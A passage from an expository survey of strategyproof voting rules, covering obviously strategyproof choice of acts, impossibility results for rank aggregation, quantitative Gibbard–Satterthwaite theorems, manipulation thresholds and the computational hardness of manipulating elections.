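Bahel and Sprumont prove that every unanimous, strategyproof rule divides the states into groups and applies a rule of one of these three types to each group. In any given state, the outcome depends on at most two voters. The last two types rely on voters having different beliefs, which they don't when everyone knows the probabilities, as in a lottery.

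Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, ask which of these rules voters could easily recognise as safe. They use a condition that Li introduced in 2017 for games played in steps. A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if some game carries it out in which, whenever a player moves, the worst outcome she could still get by being honest is at least as good as the best she could get by deviating at that point. She can then see that honesty is best without working through what the others might do. Panda and Pramanik prove that *a unanimous rule for choosing acts is obviously strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial.*

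The first of the three rules shows why. Consider two situations:

| | Ann's preferences | Bob's preferences | Site if horse 1 wins | Site if horse 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | a best, c almost as good, b worst | b best | a | b |
| Situation 2 | c best | a best, b almost as good, c worst | c | a |

Any game that carries out the rule must contain a move that separates these situations, and either Ann or Bob must make it. If Ann makes it in situation 1, honesty may lead to a and b, while deviating may lead to c and a. She prefers the second plan because it replaces a, her best site, with c, which is almost as good, and replaces b, her worst, with a. If Bob makes the move in situation 2, honesty may lead to c and a, while deviating may lead to a and b, which he prefers for the same reason. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for both, but not an obviously dominant one.

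The result depends on making the plan before the race. If the council could run the race first and then ask only the councillor whose horse won, she would obviously do best to name her favourite site.

### Whole rankings

A rule might also return a ranking of all the alternatives, as in Arrow's theorem. A hiring committee, for instance, may need to know whom to approach if its first choice declines. A ranking contains more information than a single winner, so one might hope it leaves more room for compromise.

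To define manipulation here, we need to know which rankings a voter prefers. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that she wants the result to differ from her own ranking on as few pairs as possible. The number of such pairs is the *Kemeny distance*. If her ranking is a b c, she prefers b a c, at distance 1, to c a b, at distance 2. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a closer ranking by lying. Using unanimity for pairs of alternatives, as Arrow does, Lederer proves the following:

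No anonymous, unanimous rule that returns a ranking is strategyproof if there are four alternatives and the number of voters is a multiple of 4, or if there are five or more alternatives and the number of voters is even.

The *Kemeny rule*, which returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, is anonymous and unanimous, so it cannot be strategyproof. Suppose five voters rank the alternatives a b c d, c d a b, d b a c, b c d a and a d c b. The rule returns d a b c, which has a total distance of 13 and differs from the fourth voter's ranking on four pairs. If she submits c b d a instead, three rankings tie at 13. If the tie goes to the one with c on top, the result is c d a b, which differs from her true ranking on only three pairs.

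Lederer used a SAT solver to prove the impossibility for five alternatives with two voters and for four alternatives with four voters. The formula for the first case has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses, and the solver showed in less than a minute that it is unsatisfiable. Two arguments extend the result to larger cases. Given a rule for more alternatives, one could add the extra alternatives at the bottom of every ballot in a fixed order. Unanimity would keep them at the bottom of the result, so deleting them would leave a rule for the smaller case. Given a rule for a multiple of the number of voters, one could apply it to the smaller case by copying each ballot the required number of times. If the copies of one voter switch to a false ballot one after another, no switch can bring the result closer to her true ranking, so she cannot manipulate the smaller rule either.

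The solver's proof is hard for people to follow because the shortest contradiction that Lederer found uses about 200 profiles and takes more than 20 pages to write out. Eberl and Lederer (2026) therefore had the proof assistant Isabelle check the whole theorem, including the solver's part, and published the result in Isabelle's public archive under the same title, *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*. Readers need to trust only that the formal definitions express the right conditions.

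Athanasoglou (2016), in *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*, and later work showed that with three alternatives, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably. For an odd number of voters, the reason is fairly simple. The rule follows the majority on every pair, except that in a cycle it overrides the narrowest majority. An honest ballot already strengthens every majority the voter agrees with and weakens every other, so lying cannot make the rule override a majority she would rather see overridden. To create or end a cycle, she would have to reverse at least one majority she agrees with, and in return she could gain agreement on at most one other pair. With four alternatives, majorities can form several overlapping cycles, and this argument no longer works.

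The theorem leaves some cases open:

| Alternatives | Voters | Is there an anonymous, unanimous, strategyproof rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | any number | yes |
| 4 | 2, 3 or 5 | yes, found by computer |
| 4 | a multiple of 4 | no |
| 5 or more | even | no |
| 5 or more | odd, at least 3 | not settled |

The answer in the last row is no if the rule must also rank x above y whenever all voters but one do. Lederer notes that all common rules meet this stronger condition when there are enough voters.

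The assumption about preferences matters more than these gaps. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, give the example of a professor who ranks three job candidates a b c. By Kemeny distance, she is indifferent between the rankings b a c and a c b. But suppose the department hires the highest-ranked candidate who is available. Then a c b is better for her if all three are available or only a and b are, and b a c is better only if just b and c are, so she would probably prefer a c b.

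Whether a rule that returns a ranking is strategyproof depends on how voters are assumed to compare rankings. Suppose a lie counts as a gain only if the new ranking agrees with the voter on every pair the old one did and on at least one more. Then the Kemeny rule is strategyproof for any number of alternatives. If voters may instead have any preferences over rankings that are consistent with this comparison, a dictatorship result again applies to neutral rules.

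### The semi-dictators

If anonymity is not required, some strategyproof rules for rankings have no dictator, even with many alternatives. Athanasoglou and colleagues call them *semi-dictator rules*. With two voters, the result is voter 1's ranking, except that voter 2 decides the order of the two alternatives in certain pairs of places. Suppose those pairs are the first two places and the last two. If voter 1 submits a b c d e, and voter 2 prefers b to a and e to d, the result is b a c e d.

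The pairs of places that voter 2 controls must be far enough apart that voter 1 cannot gain by misreporting, and leaving at least one place between them is enough. Suppose instead that voter 2 controls places one and two and also places three and four. If voter 1's true ranking is a b c d e and voter 2's is b a d c e, the result is b a d c e, at distance 2 from voter 1's true ranking. If voter 1 submits a c b d e, the result is a c b d e, because voter 2 also ranks a above c and b above d. This is at distance 1 from voter 1's true ranking, so voter 1 gains by misreporting.

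For two voters, only these rules and the dictatorships are unanimous, neutral and strategyproof. With more voters, committees can take over voter 2's role. The semi-dictator still keeps most of the power. With ten alternatives, for example, voter 2 can decide the order of at most three of the 45 pairs.

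## How often voters can manipulate, and how hard it is

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by lying at at least one profile. A designer might reasonably ignore such profiles if they were extremely rare, or if voters could not work out which lie to tell. Such profiles are common in small plurality elections. With five voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, some voter can gain by lying at 1,800 of the 7,776 profiles, or 23%. If we pick a profile and a voter at random and replace her ballot with a random ranking, she gets a winner she prefers about 2% of the time.

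Voters can manipulate a rule much less often if it is almost dictatorial. Suppose voter 1's favourite wins at every profile except one. With five voters and three alternatives, voters can manipulate this rule at no more than 13 profiles. A theorem about how often voters can manipulate therefore has to exclude rules that nearly coincide with a strategyproof one.

### Quantitative versions of the theorem

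The *distance* between two rules is the share of profiles at which they elect different alternatives. Five-voter plurality elects a given voter's favourite at 5/9 of the profiles, so its distance from the nearest dictatorship over all three alternatives is 4/9. It elects c, the least frequent winner, at 21% of the profiles, so we would have to change 21% of the results to leave only two possible winners.

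Three theorems show that if a rule is at least some distance ε from the trivial rules, manipulation cannot be too rare. All three assume that every profile is equally likely. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved the first, which they had announced in 2008. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, covered four or more alternatives for neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. With n voters and m alternatives, a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with at least this probability:

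| Theorem | Alternatives | Must the rule be neutral? | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | no | Cε⁶/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | yes | C′ε²/n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | yes | ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | no | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸m¹⁶⁷) |

C and C′ are positive constants, and C is extremely small. In the first two rows, the misreport is a completely random ranking. In the others, it shuffles four neighbouring alternatives on the voter's true ballot. The results also measure distance from slightly different sets of trivial rules. Friedgut and colleagues use dictatorships and rules with at most two possible winners, Isaksson and colleagues use rules that depend on only one voter, and Mossel and Rácz use the rules that are actually strategyproof.

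Neutrality is a real restriction. It rules out breaking ties alphabetically, and it fails when a candidate on the ballot is ineligible. Mossel and Rácz give the example of a dead man who received 828 votes in a 2010 election for the New York State Senate.

### How the proofs work

The proof for three alternatives follows Gibbard's route through Arrow's theorem, but it also counts the exceptions. If every voter's order of a and b is fixed, each voter can place c above both, between them or below both, which gives 3ⁿ profiles for n voters. Under a strategyproof rule, a and b cannot both win among these profiles, since no voter changes her order of the two. If both do win often, Friedgut and colleagues show that there are many cases where one voter lowers c and the winner, previously a or b, changes. No alternative has risen above the old winner in that voter's ranking, so by the argument that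 strategyproofness implies strong monotonicity, she gains by lying at one of the two profiles.

If manipulation is rare, the choice between a and b hardly depends on c. The next step is to build a collective ranking that places a above b if a wins more often than b among all profiles that keep each voter's preference between a and b. This ranking satisfies independence and seldom contains a cycle. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem, by Gil Kalai, Elchanan Mossel and Nathan Keller, imply that such a ranking nearly always matches one voter's ranking, nearly always reverses one voter's ranking, or nearly always puts the same alternative first or last. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship, to a rule that elects one voter's last choice (which that voter can easily manipulate), or to a rule with at most two possible winners.

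Isaksson and colleagues use geometry instead. Their proof treats each profile as a point on a map, where neighbouring points differ in one ballot, and groups the points into regions by winner. If a neutral rule is far from dictatorial, the regions where a and b win share a long border, and so do the regions where c and d win. The proof draws a path from each place on the first border to each place on the second. Every path must leave the first border at some point, and at least three alternatives can win around that point. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then guarantees a manipulable profile nearby. Only a limited number of paths can lead to the same manipulable profile, so there must be many such profiles.

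Without neutrality, the two borders may share an alternative. Suppose voter 1 can often switch the winner between a and b, and voter 2 can often switch it between a and c. At a profile where both have this power, we can fix everyone else's ballot and apply the original theorem to these two voters. Mossel and Rácz therefore need to show that both powers often occur at the same profile. In the main case, voter 1's power depends almost entirely on how the voters order a and b, and voter 2's on how they order a and c. These preferences are correlated, but neither determines the other. An inequality called *reverse hypercontractivity* then implies that two such events, if neither is too rare, often occur at the same profile. In the remaining cases, Mossel and Rácz find manipulable profiles near the edges of the regions where a voter has this power.

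### What the bounds mean for a large electorate

The guaranteed probabilities are far too small to matter in practice. For 1,000 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1, the bound for neutral rules is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the general bound is below 10⁻³⁶⁰. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

The theorems matter because their bounds fall only polynomially as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow, so no rule far from the trivial ones can make successful lies exponentially rare. A computer that can evaluate such a rule will need, on average, only a polynomial number of random attempts to find a profile and a lie that succeeds there.

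The true frequencies are much higher than the bounds. Under plurality, the chance that anyone can manipulate a random profile of n voters is on the order of 1/√n, so it falls tenfold when the electorate grows a hundredfold. A single ballot matters only if the leading alternatives are tied or nearly tied. When they are, a substantial fraction of voters can each change the result alone.

Groups face a similar threshold. Conitzer and Walsh report a result of Xia and Conitzer that covers a very large class of rules, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. If the number of manipulators grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of voters, their chance of being able to change the outcome tends to zero. If it grows faster, the chance tends to one. For a million voters, √n is only 1,000.

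### Why random rankings are a poor model

If every ranking is equally likely, all alternatives have the same expected support, and close contests are far more common than in real elections. The model also produces too many majority cycles. With three alternatives and a large electorate, cycles occur about 8.8% of the time under this model (Mossel 2020, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*), whereas every Australian race in Mindich's study had a Condorcet winner.

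No theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution of preferences. Friedgut and colleagues point out that, for any rule, some distribution produces only profiles where nobody can manipulate it. How well these theorems apply to a real electorate depends on how far its preferences are from uniform.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) studies how often groups of voters can manipulate, using a model with one parameter, θ. Each voter has a common ranking, say a b c, with probability θ, and a random ranking otherwise. A profile counts as manipulable if some group can vote insincerely and get a winner that all its members prefer.

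Take plurality with three candidates and θ = 10%. About 45% of voters prefer b to a, and a has about 40% of the first places. If everyone who prefers b to a votes for b, then b wins. With θ = 20%, only 40% prefer b to a, while a has about 47% of the first places, so the attempt fails. The switch comes at θ = 1/7, or about 14%. In large electorates, a group can almost always manipulate plurality below this threshold and almost never above it. Durand proves that all the standard rules based on rankings have such a threshold, apart from a few small cases that depend on tie-breaking:

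| Rule | Threshold with 3 candidates | With 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0% | 15% |
| Maximin (elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best) | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny rule | 14% | 23% |
| Black's rule (elects the Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none) | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 73% |
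| Veto (elects the candidate with the fewest last places) | 100% | 100% |

A lower threshold is better, because the rule then needs less agreement among voters to resist manipulation. Durand compared these predictions with two real preference datasets, one from Netflix and one from the election-reform group FairVote. The absolute rates of manipulability differed greatly between the two, but the model ranked most rules correctly in both. It was less accurate for some rules, including those based on last-place rankings.

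These rates measure how often a group has an opportunity to manipulate, but the group may fail to use it. Members have to coordinate, and some may object to voting insincerely. Australian parties have lost support among their own voters after advising them to vote tactically.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure the power of a lie without assuming any distribution. They count how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot it would take to give her a result at least as good as her best lie does. In the five-voter example, voter 5 gets b by lying. Her lie is worth two votes, because one extra honest ballot, c b a, would create a three-way tie that a wins, while two would elect c, her favourite.

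With n voters and m candidates, a lie is worth, in the worst case, about n/2 votes under plurality and n − 1 under instant-runoff voting. Under the Borda count it is worth m − 2, however many people vote. With 1,000 voters and four candidates, these numbers are 500, 999 and 2. Berker and colleagues also prove a new quantitative version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If an anonymous, onto rule has a single limit on the value of a lie for electorates of every size, that limit is at least m − 2, so no such rule is better than the Borda count by this measure.

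Durand's results point the other way, with instant-runoff voting at the top and the Borda count near the bottom. Durand counts how often some group can gain, while Berker and colleagues measure the most a single voter's lie can be worth at any profile. A designer who fears organised blocs should give more weight to Durand's measure. Berker and colleagues' measure matters more if voters must choose between working out a clever ballot and persuading like-minded neighbours to vote.

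### Computational hardness as protection

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that a rule might be safe in practice if finding a successful lie took too much computation. They considered a voter who knows the rule and everyone else's ballots, and wants to know whether any ballot she could cast would elect a particular alternative.

For many rules, a simple greedy method quickly determines whether a voter can make a target alternative win. The voter ranks the target first, then fills each following place with any remaining alternative that can go there without beating the target. If at some place none can, no ballot will make the target win.

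In the earlier Borda example, the other four ballots are two of a b c and two of b c a, and the voter wants a to win. Those ballots give a four points, b six and c two. Putting a first raises it to six. If b took second place, it would have seven points and win, so the voter puts c second and b last. Then a and b tie at six, and a wins on the tie-break. For ten alternatives, the method needs at most 45 checks, whereas trying every ballot would take millions. It works for any rule that elects the alternative with the highest score, provided that the scores can be computed quickly and that an alternative's score never falls when nothing has risen above it on any ballot. Plurality, maximin and Copeland's rule, with simple tie-breaking, meet these conditions.

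The method fails for *second-order Copeland*. An alternative's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats in majority contests, and its second-order score is the sum of the Copeland scores of those rivals. Reordering two alternatives far below the target can change their Copeland scores and therefore the target's second-order score, so the voter cannot fill her ballot one place at a time.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that manipulating this rule is *NP-hard*. An algorithm that always solved the problem in polynomial time would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant-runoff voting, where a small change to one ballot can alter the order of elimination.

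### Why hardness gives little protection

NP-hardness implies that any method for finding a manipulation will be slow in the worst case, but the elections that make it slow may never occur. For instant-runoff voting with n voters and m candidates, Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n × 1.62ᵐ. With ten candidates, 1.62ᵐ is only about 124. In experiments, the algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates, where the worst case would take impractically long.

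The results also require the number of alternatives to grow without limit. With three alternatives, a voter can try all six ballots under any rule.

Manipulation can be hard even with few alternatives if a group manipulates together and votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do. Suppose three alternatives, a, b and c, compete under the veto rule, and the group can elect a only by dividing its last places equally between b and c. The members must then split their weights into two equal sums, which is NP-hard. But this problem is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, and in Toby Walsh's experiments with the veto rule, only artificial, finely balanced elections were difficult.

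Approximate methods further weaken the computational barrier to manipulation. Finding the right pair of ballots is NP-hard for two voters manipulating the Borda count together, but a greedy method can elect a group's candidate with at most one more manipulator than the minimum needed.

The quantitative theorems add a more general objection by showing that random attempts at manipulation succeed with a probability that is not exponentially small. Friedgut and colleagues caution that this is not quite conclusive, because real votes are not uniformly random and a small minority of voters might account for all the successes, while the rest could not gain by lying.

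### How much a manipulator needs to know

The computational results assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. Real voters have polls at best, and this lack of information may prevent manipulation more effectively than computational hardness does.

*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* gives the exact number of other ballots a voter must know before she can lie without risk. In one case, voters choose a set of objects, such as new members of a club, and each is accepted if enough voters include it. If there are 101 voters and each candidate needs 51 votes, a voter who knows fewer than 51 of the other 100 ballots has no safe lie, because the unknown ballots might leave every candidate exactly one vote short. The result would then be whatever set she submits, so any lie would give her a worse outcome than honesty. If she knows 51 ballots, a safe lie is sometimes possible.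 If one vote is enough to admit a candidate, knowing a single ballot can suffice.

Voters may also take risks based on probabilities. In *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) describe a plurality voter who ranks the candidates c a b and thinks each other voter is equally likely to rank them a b c or b a c. She expects c to lose, so she gains by voting for a. Her vote matters only if a and b are almost level, so her gain in expected utility is of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

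Uncertainty about how others will vote does not by itself remove the impossibility. In 2011 Andrew McLennan considered rules under which honesty only has to be best on average for a voter who believes the other voters' rankings are independent draws from one distribution, whatever that distribution is. He proved that if there are at least three alternatives and such a rule is also anonymous and Pareto-optimal, it must pick a ballot at random and elect that ballot's top choice.

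Leung and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that voters' beliefs are *coarse*, meaning that they use only round probabilities, such as whole percentages. One of their rules elects the plurality leader if it is ahead by more than about √n votes. Otherwise the rule eliminates every candidate further behind than that, transfers their ballots and repeats. When it can eliminate nobody else, it applies ordinary plurality to the remaining candidates. In the example, c drops out and the voter's ballot counts for a anyway, so she has no reason to abandon c. If the electorate is large enough, no voter with coarse beliefs can expect to gain more than an exponentially small amount by lying. Without coarseness, a voter might expect c to finish almost exactly √n votes behind the leader, and her ballot could then decide whether c is eliminated.
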